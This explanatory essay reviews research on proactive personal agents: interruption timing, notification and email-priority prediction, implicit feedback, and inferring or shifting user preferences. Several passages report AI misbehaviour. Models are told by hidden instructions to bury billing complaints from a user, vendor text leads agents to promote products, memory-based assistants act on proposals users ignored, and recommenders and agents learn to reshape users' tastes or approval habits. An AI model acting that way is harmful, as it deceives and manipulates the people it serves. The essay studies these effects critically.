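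In the editing task, the best moment to interrupt was after the last correction and before saving. The worst was after someone had positioned the cursor and before they typed the change. People took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume their task when interrupted at the best moments, 6.69 seconds at the worst moments and 5.66 seconds at random ones. They also rated the best-timed interruptions as less annoying, although those differences fell just short of statistical significance.

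Random moments are the fairest comparison because ordinary alerts arrive regardless of the task. Compared with random timing, good timing saves 3.6 seconds per alert, or three minutes over a day with 50 alerts. The benefit may be larger in real work, where people have more to remember. Iqbal and Bailey cite studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to return to an interrupted activity. Bailey and Konstan (2005) also concluded that delaying an alert by a few seconds, until the user is between tasks, can greatly reduce the disruption.

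In the 2005 experiment, a researcher watched each person's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand. Iqbal and Bailey later built Oasis, which automatically detects pauses, or breakpoints, and classifies them as fine, medium or coarse. For a programmer, switching from editing code to running it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the program for a media player is a coarse one. Interruptions do less harm at coarse breakpoints, but these occur less often.

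Each alert in Oasis therefore has a maximum wait, after which the system delivers it even if no suitable breakpoint has occurred. An email about a diagram the user is drawing might wait up to five minutes for a fine breakpoint, while a reminder about a talk can wait for a coarse one. The application that sends the alert sets the breakpoint size and the maximum wait, so the estimate of how much a delay matters still has to come from outside Oasis.

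*Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) found that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when alerts came at breakpoints, or pauses in their work, than when they came immediately. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling the three sizes of breakpoint apart. This is probably good enough for a personal agent, because even a small pause is a better time to interrupt than the middle of a sentence.

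### Learning which alerts a person wants

Better timing doesn't help much if the user never wanted the alert. *PrefMiner* (Mehrotra, Hendley and Musolesi, 2016) describes an Android app that learns which notifications its user dismisses and proposes rules for blocking them. The app groups each source app's notifications by the words in their titles, so it can block Facebook's game invitations without blocking its birthday notifications. A rule can also depend on location, such as one that blocks WhatsApp messages from a particular person only when the user is at work.

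The researchers first tried the method on 11,185 notifications that 18 people had already received. They kept only rules that were right at least 80% of the time in the data used to learn them. These rules caught about 35% of the notifications that people had dismissed, and more than 90% of the notifications they would have blocked were ones people had dismissed. Location improved the predictions, but the time of day and the user's physical activity didn't.

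In a 15-day trial, PrefMiner proposed 179 rules to 16 people, who accepted 102 (57%). Individual acceptance rates ranged from 20% to 80%. The accepted rules blocked an average of 12 of the roughly 71 notifications that arrived each day. These blocked notifications made up 46% of those that the app blocked or the user dismissed.

Mehrotra and colleagues also report that 100% of the blocked notifications were unwanted, but they counted a notification as unwanted whenever the user had accepted the rule that blocked it. A user who accepted a rule blocking Alice's messages at work could still have wanted the one about a burst pipe. The 57% is somewhat inflated because the researchers left out a participant who had rejected every rule. In a final questionnaire, 12 people mostly disagreed that the app had blocked notifications they wanted, though people can't easily judge messages they never saw.

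Showing the rules to users was still a good decision. A user can reject a bad rule before it does damage, which she can't do with a model that silently scores each message. Users rejected 43% of the rules, which also suggests that an agent would often go wrong if it acted on such patterns without asking.

### What carries over from one person to another

Some of these signals work even for people the system has no data on. In both office studies, talking and phone calls helped identify bad moments to interrupt. Iqbal and Bailey also report that observers who watched recordings of computer tasks mostly agreed with the people who had done the tasks about where the breakpoints were. Oasis therefore comes with ready-made models, which a user can replace with personal ones if they don't work well for her.

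Willingness to be interrupted generalizes much less well from one person to another, even when they have the same job. One researcher in the study by Fogarty and colleagues chose the "most interruptible" rating 67 times out of 105. Another never chose it in 68 ratings, and chose "least interruptible" half the time. An agent that treated them alike would interrupt the second far too often or hold back unnecessarily with the first.

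But personal models need enough data to be useful. When Hudson and colleagues built a separate model for each of their four administrators, accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 81.9%, in most cases no better than the shared model's. They suspect that each person had given too few ratings. PrefMiner learned faster because a phone produces dozens of examples a day without its owner having to answer questions. When the researchers replayed their data day by day, the 80% rules caught 25% to 35% of dismissed notifications by the end of the first week.

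A sensible compromise is to start with other people's data and gradually give the user's own more weight. Fogarty and colleagues tried this by adding the managers' ratings to a model trained on researchers' ratings, counting each manager's rating a fifth as much as a researcher's. The managers' ratings helped when the model had few from researchers, but made no difference once it had many.

None of this reveals a particular person's cost of waiting. Sensors can detect that the account manager is on the phone, and PrefMiner could learn that she always opens this client's messages, but her cost of waiting, 6 units a minute, depends on a brochure, a printer and a contract. Researchers have tested predictions of the cost of interrupting much more thoroughly than predictions of the cost of waiting.

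### Worth doing and worth interrupting for

Priorities could only help by telling the user something. A proactive agent can also work without telling her, so it has two decisions to make about each item:

- Is the work worth doing? It is if the probability that she needs it, multiplied by the benefit to her, exceeds the cost of doing it.
- Is it worth interrupting her? It is if the loss from waiting until she would next look exceeds the cost of the interruption.

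Suppose that on the morning the supplier's notice arrives, the agent estimates a 30% chance that the operations lead wants to cut seats. If she does, a list of unused seats and a draft reply would save her work worth 5 units. The expected benefit is therefore 1.5 units, which exceeds the 0.2 units of computing needed to prepare them, so the agent should do the work. Interrupting her would cost 10 units, while waiting until tomorrow's brief would cost almost nothing, so the agent should wait until then to tell her.

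If the agent could help only by interrupting her, it shouldn't do this work that morning. Even if she certainly wanted to cut seats, the benefit of 5 would be less than the interruption cost of 10. Many small jobs that would never justify an alert are worth preparing silently. But the client's message about the brochure may need an immediate alert even though the agent has nothing to prepare.

Before language models, *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* proposed forecasting what a user would attend to next to decide what a computer should calculate or fetch in advance. An agent can now prepare a finished reply in the same way. The eventual interruption then demands less of the user, because approving a good draft takes less effort than writing one.

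Finishing the preparation isn't itself a reason to interrupt the user. Claude Duet does message its user when it finishes a task, and she may be waiting for the result if she asked for it. If she didn't ask, the result can usually go in the next brief, because the time the agent finishes is unrelated to how much a delay would harm her.

Prepared work can also go out of date. In late October, someone may start using one of the ten idle seats, so the agent should check the list again before showing it to the operations lead. If she still hasn't dealt with the notice by the afternoon of October 31, the agent should interrupt her, even if she is busy.

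## How well can software predict which messages matter to one person?

The Priorities system learned from messages that a person had sorted by urgency. Google couldn't ask millions of Gmail users to do that, so when it launched Priority Inbox in 2010, it learned from their behaviour instead. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, 2010) defines an important message as one that the user acts on within a certain number of days after it arrives, for example by opening or replying to it. A message counted as neither important nor unimportant if the user had had no chance to see it.

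Gmail used hundreds of clues to predict which messages would matter to a user. Some were about the sender, such as the share of the sender's mail that the user reads. Others included words from the kinds of messages the user had recently tended to act on, whether the user had started the conversation, and the labels the user's filters applied.

Each prediction was the sum of two scores, one from a global model trained on everyone's mail and one from a personal model that adjusted for how the user differed from the average. The scores are logarithms of odds. For example, the global model might give the agency's newsletter a score of −2, which corresponds to a 12% chance that a recipient will act on it. The copywriter who wrote the newsletter opens every issue immediately, so her personal model adds 3, and the total of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that she will act on it.

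Gmail also needed a threshold for marking messages as important. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users differed greatly in how much mail they wanted marked, and that their actions didn't reveal this preference. Gmail therefore adjusted a user's threshold when she repeatedly corrected its markings in the same direction. In terms of Horvitz's rule, users' behaviour helped estimate the probability but not the utilities.

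Gmail's Priority Inbox predicted users' behaviour with about 80% accuracy. Most of its errors were messages that it rated unimportant but the user acted on. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of these weren't real mistakes, because people also read mail they consider unimportant.

Another test used 160,000 messages whose importance users had marked by hand, which is closer to the users' own judgement. The global model got 45% of these wrong. Adding personal models reduced the error to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. People mostly mark a message when the system has misjudged it, so the error on ordinary mail was probably much lower. Still, the improvement is good evidence that importance differs from person to person.

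Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading email than colleagues who didn't use it but received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported a 15% difference among Gmail users in general. People who chose to use the feature may have differed from those who didn't, which could explain part of both differences.

### Replies and postponed messages

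Replying takes more effort than opening a message, so a reply might be a better sign that the message mattered. Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, tried to predict replies to about 350,000 emails from a technology company that had since closed. In their test, 8% of the emails got a reply. Their best model ranked an email that got a reply above one that didn't 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

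The model also predicted whether a reply would take less than 25 minutes, between 25 minutes and about four hours, or longer. It was right 46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Past replies were the best guide to whether an email would get an answer, but the time it was sent was the best guide to how quickly. The typical reply to a weekend email took at least 13 times as long as one to a weekday email, so a fast reply may mean only that the message arrived during office hours.

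Emails that contained a request got replies about twice as often as other emails (15% compared with 7%). But the typical reply took longer (81 minutes compared with 55), perhaps because people had to do something before they could answer. An agent that treated fast replies as a sign of urgency would tend to rank requests too low.

Yang and colleagues counted an email as answered if any recipient replied, and more than half of the emails had several recipients. If the supplier had written to both the office manager and the operations lead, a reply from either would have counted. This makes the results less useful for an agent that has to decide what matters to one particular recipient.

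A missing reply is also weak evidence that a message was unimportant. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) found that people answer a smaller share of their messages on days when they receive more.

People also postpone messages that matter. For *Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019), Sarrafzadeh, Awadallah and colleagues interviewed 15 people at Microsoft and analysed two weeks of activity by 40,000 Outlook users. About a quarter of replies and forwards came some time after the user had first read the message. Postponed messages were twice as likely as others to ask for a reply, and slightly more likely to come from an important sender. People postponed messages mainly because of the time or effort they would take, though one person sometimes waited to avoid seeming too available.

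The team then tried to predict which messages people would return to. They used messages that people had flagged or marked as unread, the clearest signs that someone intends to come back. People replied to or forwarded only 14% of these in a later session. The model identified 65% of that group, but three out of four of its positive predictions were wrong. Its two most useful predictors were message length and the number of other messages waiting, neither of which measures how much a message matters.

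People may have dealt with some of the other 86% in ways the logs didn't record. If the operations lead flags the supplier's notice and then phones the supplier, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues would count the notice as a message she never returned to.

Software can instead be trained on what people say is urgent. Zheng, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *PersoNo*, asked 18 people to rate 90 messages as urgent or not, and recorded how they responded to 108 others while using a mixed-reality headset. Classifiers trained on the ratings predicted responses about as well as classifiers trained on earlier responses. The final system, which used language models, was 81.5% accurate but missed 38% of the messages that people treated as urgent. The messages came from a public collection, with the names of participants' friends and bosses added, so ignoring one had no real consequences.

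### Argo, which learns from a larger model

A language model can judge a message without any record of what its recipient did. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses one this way to label email for a large, unnamed email service. It gives each email a priority from 1 to 5 and decides whether the email is urgent and whether it needs a reply, another action or a meeting.

OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, rather than any user, assigned all of these labels. The emails came from three public collections: those of managers at the energy company Enron, the American health official Anthony Fauci, and Hillary Clinton when she was secretary of state.

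Ray and colleagues estimate that labelling the world's email with GPT-4.1 would cost $5 billion to $10 billion a month, so Argo imitates GPT-4.1's labels at lower cost. For yes-or-no labels, it converts each email into a list of numbers and runs a small neural network on them. For priority, it uses a small language model first and a larger one only if the small model's confidence is too low. Argo costs 148 to 167 times less than GPT-4.1, and Ray and colleagues report a negligible loss of quality.

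But Ray and colleagues measured quality as agreement with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 was wrong about what mattered to an Enron manager, Argo would get a perfect score by making the same mistake. Argo also rates each email by its content, and they leave the use of a person's job or feedback to future work. So it would probably rate the supplier's notice no higher for the operations lead than for the office manager.

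GPT-4.1 also seems to have barely distinguished importance from urgency. In a sample of 8,000 Enron emails, it labelled more than 96% of those with a priority of 4 as urgent. An agent that relied on such labels would probably either underrate the supplier's notice, which matters but can wait, or interrupt the operations lead about it too soon.

Argo is still useful because it is cheap enough to run on every message, so a service can save an expensive model for the few that need a closer look. Ray and colleagues also suggest that when too many emails arrive at once, a service could give some employees cheaper, less accurate labels, depending on their rank and budget. The office manager's agent might then miss more important messages than her boss's agent because of her rank or budget, rather than anything in her mail.

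### One person's inbox, labelled by its owner

*Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) instead tested predictions against the recipient's own judgement. It compared eleven systems on 231 Italian and English emails from one inbox, labelled by its owner. An agent was already sorting this inbox every day. Its stored label for the type of message, such as a request or a newsletter, was right only 28% of the time, whereas calling every message an "update" would have been right 57% of the time. Nobody had noticed the low accuracy because the agent's records contained only its own answers.

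The new systems were of three kinds. One was a classical baseline, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of words and learns from the owner's labels. Others were typed decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The rest were ordinary generative language models. Neither kind of language model had learned from this owner's labels. Here is how often some of the systems agreed with the owner, and how many of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task they would have ignored:

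| System | Urgency | Needs a reply | Needs action within 48 hours | Is noise | Needed emails ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 70% | 74% | 91% | 52% | – |
| Simple classifier | 74% | 83% | 93% | 90% | 12 |
| Tev1 0.8B, a small decision model | 25% | 71% | 84% | 63% | 25 |
| Nimble v4-max, a hosted decision model | 71% | 81% | 81% | 86% | 8 |
| Jev, a hosted decision model | 55% | 79% | 86% | 78% | 3 |
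| Gemma 4 26B, a generative model | 63% | 80% | 85% | 81% | 3 |

After about 200 examples, the simple classifier had the highest accuracy on every label. But with so few emails, gaps of less than about eight points could be due to chance, and on each label at least one hosted model did not differ significantly from the classifier. The small decision models predicted urgency poorly because they rated most messages medium or high, while the owner rated 70% of all messages low.

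"Needs action within 48 hours" was the hardest label because only 20 of the 231 emails had it. A system that always answered "no" would be 91% accurate and never create a task, and none of the language models was more accurate than that. When Lucca turned the predictions into actions, the classifier, Nimble and Gemma each found only a quarter of the tasks. Nimble created 33 tasks, of which 28 were useless. The classifier created only 7, of which 2 were useless, but it had few examples to learn from. An agent that looks for rare, urgent items will often face this problem.

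A simple rule helped more than a better model would have. Some of the mail came from software that monitors the owner's systems, and Lucca added a rule that a reported problem creates a task while an all-clear doesn't. The rule, together with information about who sent each message, raised the share of tasks that Gemma found from 25% to 65%.

The sender's relationship to the owner, such as client, supplier or family, was much easier to predict. For 63% of the emails, the owner had already labelled another email from the same address, and copying the relationship from it was right 98.6% of the time. This accuracy was nearly guaranteed, because the owner labelled the relationship for each contact rather than each message. Even so, the result supports looking up the relationship instead of guessing it from the text, which Gemma did with only 60% accuracy. For new senders, Lucca recommends asking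 the user.

However, knowing the sender's relationship to the user isn't enough to tell how much a message matters. One client may write to report a mistake in a printed brochure, and another to chat about the next one. When Lucca gave the systems the correct relationship for every email, they found no more tasks than with the copied ones.

### Which mistakes are worse?

The most accurate system in the table ignored four times as many needed emails as Gemma did. Whether that makes it worse depends on what a miss costs. Lucca counts a useless task as 1, an unnecessary draft as 0.5 and a piece of noise left in the inbox as 1. By this measure, the classifier's false alarms cost 9.5 and Gemma's cost 69.5. If a miss costs 10, the totals are

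classifier: 12 × 10 + 9.5 = 129.5

Gemma: 3 × 10 + 69.5 = 99.5

Gemma has a lower total penalty than the classifier only if each miss carries a penalty above about 6.7. A stricter threshold for ignoring mail reduced the classifier's misses from 12 to 7, but left 33 unimportant messages in the inbox instead of 4. None of the differences in total penalty between the leading systems was statistically significant, so an owner's choice of threshold may matter as much as the choice of model.

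### Can somebody else supply the labels?

Lucca also asked two other people to label 60 of the emails without seeing the owner's answers. They closely agreed with the owner on the type of message, with scores of 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On whether an email needed a reply, the scores were only 0.15 and 0.05. The owner thought 18 of the 60 needed a reply, while each of the others thought 5 did.

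The sample is small and comes from one inbox, but the result is a serious problem for systems like Argo. GPT-4.1 was in much the same position as those two people when it decided which of an Enron manager's emails needed a reply. Outsiders can apparently recognise a newsletter or a request, but they can't tell from the text whom the inbox's owner feels obliged to answer. When Lucca scored the systems against either outsider's labels instead of the owner's, the simple classifier lost its lead on urgency, replies, tasks and noise, so part of its advantage came from having learned the owner's habits.

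The owner's labels are also an imperfect standard, because the owner often confirmed or corrected a model's suggestion instead of labeling the message without one. This may have made the models look better than they were. Lucca expects the classifier's weights and thresholds to be useless for anyone else, so another user would have to label her own mail.

### Senders write the evidence

Most of these systems depend heavily on text written by people who may want more of the user's attention than she wants to give. The agent in Lucca's study originally judged urgency largely by words such as "urgent", "asap" and "deadline". It was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rated every message as low urgency.

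A sender can easily add such words. Several of the online sellers interviewed in *DAIEM* (2025), a study of informal internet trade, put limited-time offers and similar cues in their posts because the platform's algorithm then shows the posts to more people. If agents gave weight to the same words, senders would have a reason to use them more. The importance tags that senders can attach to emails aren't much help either. In the company that Yang and colleagues studied, fewer than 3% of emails had one, and leaving the tags out barely changed the predictions.

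People also disagree about what urgency means. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) examines how readers judge phishing emails (fraudulent messages) that a language model has tailored to the recipient. Of the comments that cited urgency or pressure as a reason to trust or distrust an email, 52.4% cited it as a reason for trust and 47.6% as a warning.

Companies can also try to influence the agent instead of its user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that what a provider writes about its product can lead a proactive agent to promote it, and that simulated users then approved it more often.

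The company that operates an agent has even more control over what its user sees. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, gave six models an inbox of 20 messages to sort for a product manager. Hidden instructions pressured the models to keep certain topics, such as billing complaints, from the user. Anthropic's Claude almost never did so. When the instructions explicitly allowed manipulation, four of the other five models buried messages on those topics over 25 percentage points more often than other messages the user should have seen.

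An agent is harder to mislead if it relies more on evidence that senders don't control, such as the user's calendar, her budget and what she has told it about her plans. This also protects her from senders who would rather she overlooked something. For example, the supplier has no reason to put "urgent" in the subject line, because it earns an extra $6,000 if the operations lead misses the new renewal date.

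## What does a user's behaviour reveal about priorities, and what does it hide?

The operations lead decides whether to open a supplier's message, answer it or delete it unread, whatever the supplier writes in the subject line. These choices are implicit feedback, which is evidence about a person's preferences that she gives while doing something else. Gmail's Priority Inbox learned from implicit feedback, and so do most recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, songs or posts to show each user.

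Early recommenders relied on ratings, such as stars for films. In the era of the mobile web, the field moved to clicks, purchases and viewing time (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026, *Who Are We Recommending To?*). In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would reply or linger for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

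A common method, matrix factorization, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. It predicts interest by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the operations lead's numbers are 0.2 and 0.9, and those of an article about software prices are 0.1 and 1. Her predicted interest is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. For an article about typefaces with the numbers 1 and 0, it is 0.2. The software starts with random numbers and adjusts them until the items a user engaged with tend to score higher than the items she didn't, so nobody decides what each number stands for.

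This works for films and songs because thousands of people have watched or heard each one. A message about a brochure may have only one recipient, so a personal agent has to learn from features that messages share, such as the sender and the topic.

### The case for watching instead of asking

Users rarely rate an AI assistant's responses. *UXBench* (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with AI assistants and found only 65 in which the user had clicked "dislike". The same sessions contained 10,337 cases of a user repeating a request and 4,773 of a user rephrasing one.

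Implicit feedback also requires no extra work from the user. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites evidence that frequent requests for ratings can make users less satisfied. It studies mouse and eye movements because chat assistants have hardly any of the click data that search engines learn from. A proactive agent has more behaviour to learn from, because its user approves, edits, rejects and undoes its work throughout the day.

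Finally, behaviour can show that a user's priorities have changed before they tell anyone. If the operations lead starts looking up the prices of rival software, an agent with access to her browser could suspect that she is unhappy with her supplier.

### What does it mean when a user does nothing?

Most implicit feedback consists of things people didn't do, which are hard to interpret. A skipped video may reflect disinterest, inattention or circumstances, as *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026) points out. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is happy with an answer but doesn't copy it. A system that counts every missing click as a "no" would wrongly learn that she disliked the answer.

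An agent can also make the opposite mistake and count silence as a "yes". Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, using pairs of invented conversation histories. In one pair, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one history and changes the subject in the other. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed, and ask if the user changed the subject.

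Chen and colleagues tried four inexpensive language models, each with several kinds of memory. The best combinations got both halves right in only 23% of pairs. More memory sometimes made results worse. With one memory system, a Qwen model carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored, and 53% when the researchers also gave it the text of the assistant's proposals. Recording whether the user had accepted each proposal helped two of the three models for which they report figures, but left Google's Gemini near zero.

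An ignored proposal is at best weak evidence about what the user wants, and it doesn't belong in a permission ledger like the one Tang and colleagues propose.

### Behaviour and considered preference

Even a clear action can mislead an agent about what its user wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommender to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would have been fine.

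Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and it counts only the thoughtful self's preferences as what she really wants. Imagine the designer scrolling through a feed. After each item, there is a probability *q* that his thoughtful self still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item tempts his impulsive self into viewing the next one regardless. On average, he views

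1/(1 − *q*) items while he still wants to, and another *p*/(1 − *p*) after he would rather have stopped.

Suppose each item he wants is worth 2 to him, and viewing any item costs 1 because he could be doing something else. He gains 1 from each wanted item and loses 1 on each unwanted one. The service can then lengthen his visits in two very different ways:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Average items viewed | Average net value to him |
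|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting items | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More tempting items | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

The service records eight items either way, so it can't tell which change it has made. If it makes the items still more tempting, his visits keep getting longer until *p* passes 0.83, when a visit does him more harm than good and he stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the temptation varies, the level that produces the most engagement leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. The service in their model isn't designed to exploit anybody, only to treat what people do as what they want.

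In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied the gap between engagement and preference among 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than chronological ones. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

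Asking users what they prefer also introduces bias. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each user had rated highest, the selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, so a larger pool might give a better result.

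A personal agent should trust some actions more than others as evidence of what matters to its user. Few people read invoices on impulse, so opening one is a fair sign that it matters. Opening a lively group chat is a much weaker sign, and an agent that ranked items by how often the user opened them would put the chat above a supplier's notice. Approving a payment or correcting a draft takes some thought, so it probably says more about what the user wants on reflection than a click does.

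### What the agent never showed

A user can't react to a message she hasn't seen. Suppose the operations lead receives 1,000 messages in a month, and her agent shows her 50 and hides 950. She acts on 45 of the 50, so the agent appears to be 90% accurate. If 10 of the hidden messages were important, her behaviour wouldn't reveal it. The error can also reinforce itself, because she won't open a supplier's mail if the agent hides it, and the agent may then treat the unopened mail as evidence that the supplier is unimportant to her.

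If she checks a random sample of the hidden messages and finds nothing important, that is only weak evidence that the agent has missed nothing. With 10 important messages among the 950, a sample of 50 would include none of them 58% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, she would have to read about 245 messages, which would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

An agent can use random checks to estimate how many important messages it hid. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses a method from medical statistics that weights each observation by one divided by its chance of being observed. Each hidden message had a 50 in 950 chance of being in the check, so each one in the check stands for 19. If the operations lead finds one important message in the check, the agent estimates that it hid 19 important messages in total.

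This estimate is right on average, since the check finds a mean of 0.53 important messages and 0.53 × 19 = 10. In any one month, though, it is usually far off. It is 0 in 58% of months, 19 in another 33%, and never 10. It varies this much because each hidden message had only a small chance of being checked. After twenty such months, she would have found about ten important messages, and the agent could estimate its rate of misses reasonably well.

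The same weights can improve the predictions themselves. Schnabel and colleagues trained a recommender on Yahoo users' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate, then tested it on ratings of songs picked at random. People mostly rate songs they like, so ordinary training gives a distorted picture of their taste. Reweighting reduced the average error from 1.15 to 0.81 points. In a simulated coat shop, the error fell less, from 0.92 to 0.86 on a five-point scale.

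The method needs every item to have some chance of being seen. If an agent never shows its user any mail from unknown senders, no weighting can recover what she would have done with it. The method also needs accurate estimates of those chances. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls estimating them an open problem in complicated settings, although Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor estimates were better than ignoring the problem. A personal agent has an advantage because it decides what to show and can record the chance it gave each message. Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate the chances for the Yahoo data using a small random sample of ratings.

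An agent that hides messages from its user should show her a few of them at random, perhaps three at the bottom of each morning's brief. Most will be worthless, and reading them will take a little of her attention every day. This seems worthwhile, because without a random sample neither she nor the agent can measure how often it hides something important.

### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

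Suppose the agent could see everything the operations lead does. It has watched her renew software contracts for years, and she renews eight out of ten after the deadline, paying a surcharge each time. Here are four explanations:

- She wants to avoid surcharges but forgets the dates.
- She prefers to renew late and thinks the surcharge is worth paying.
- She has no preferences at all and just happens to behave like this.
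- She wants the opposite of what any sensible observer would suppose, and she reliably fails to get it.

The last two are absurd, but all four fit the record. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is a general problem. They describe a person by her goals and by a "planner", which turns her goals into actions and includes her biases and lapses. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the same behaviour.

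More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually can, doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they show that this favours the absurd ones. "She has no preferences" requires only a description of her behaviour, while "She wants to avoid surcharges but forgets" also requires a description of when and how she forgets. Reversing both her goals and her planner adds hardly anything to the program, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

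The result about the absurd explanations holds for any reasonable programming language, but what counts as reasonable is disputed. The claim that the sensible explanation is much longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human judgements about rationality are complicated and inconsistent.

To get any further, an observer has to add normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. Researchers often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make random mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The operations lead's odds of renewing late are 4 to 1, so an agent using this model would infer that renewing late is worth ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more to her than renewing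 on time, and would leave her alone.

Another researcher might assume that she always wants to renew on time but remembers only two dates in ten. This assumption predicts exactly the same record, and an agent that adopted it would send her reminders. Some researchers build particular biases of this kind, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and estimate them together with the person's goals.

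The agent can test the two assumptions by reminding her. If she then renews nine out of ten contracts on time, forgetfulness is the better explanation, assuming a reminder changes what she remembers and not what she wants. This is another normative assumption, but few people would dispute it.

The theorem is therefore less damaging in practice than it sounds, because nobody builds an agent without assumptions about people. Humans can infer one another's goals because they share many of these assumptions, and a language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed a lot of them too. But the theorem does mean that more data can't be relied on to correct a wrong assumption. An agent that mistakes forgetfulness for preference will only become more confident in that mistake with each late renewal.

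### When the system changes what people want

A user's preferences can change while a system is learning them, because what a recommender shows people can change their tastes. A system that learns to maximise engagement over a long period can do so either by finding what people like or by making them like what is easy to provide.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised it over a longer period. They also trained a long-term version whose goal gave equal weight to engagement and to two other measures: how much users would have valued the same items under their original preferences, and how much they would have valued them under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

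| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with added measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards tastes that made them more predictable. What users ended up choosing had no value by their original standards. The added measures prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes increased engagement, so the experiment shows that a system can learn to do this, but not how often real systems do.

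It is also hard to say what the system should do instead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one is worth −100 by his present standards, but it converts him, so each later one is worth +100. The total over three steps is 100, so a system that adds up Bob's satisfaction, judging each step by his standards at the time, should convert him.

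Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but it would hold people to views they might have outgrown. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues examine eight such objectives and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

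There is little evidence so far on how large these effects are in real products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds limited direct evidence that companies' deployed systems shape preferences for profit, though several studies show that conversations with language models can change people's opinions. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' political polarisation over periods of up to three months.

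A proactive agent could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If its developer trains it to maximise approvals, it may do best by getting its user into the habit of approving without reading. The approval rate would rise, and both the developer and the agent would take this as a sign that the agent understood her better. Comparing her approvals with a few decisions she makes without seeing the agent's suggestion would help detect this.

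### When the agent supplies the behaviour

Agents also create a new kind of false evidence when they open messages, click on links and buy things, because a shop or an email service may record the agent's behaviour as the user's.

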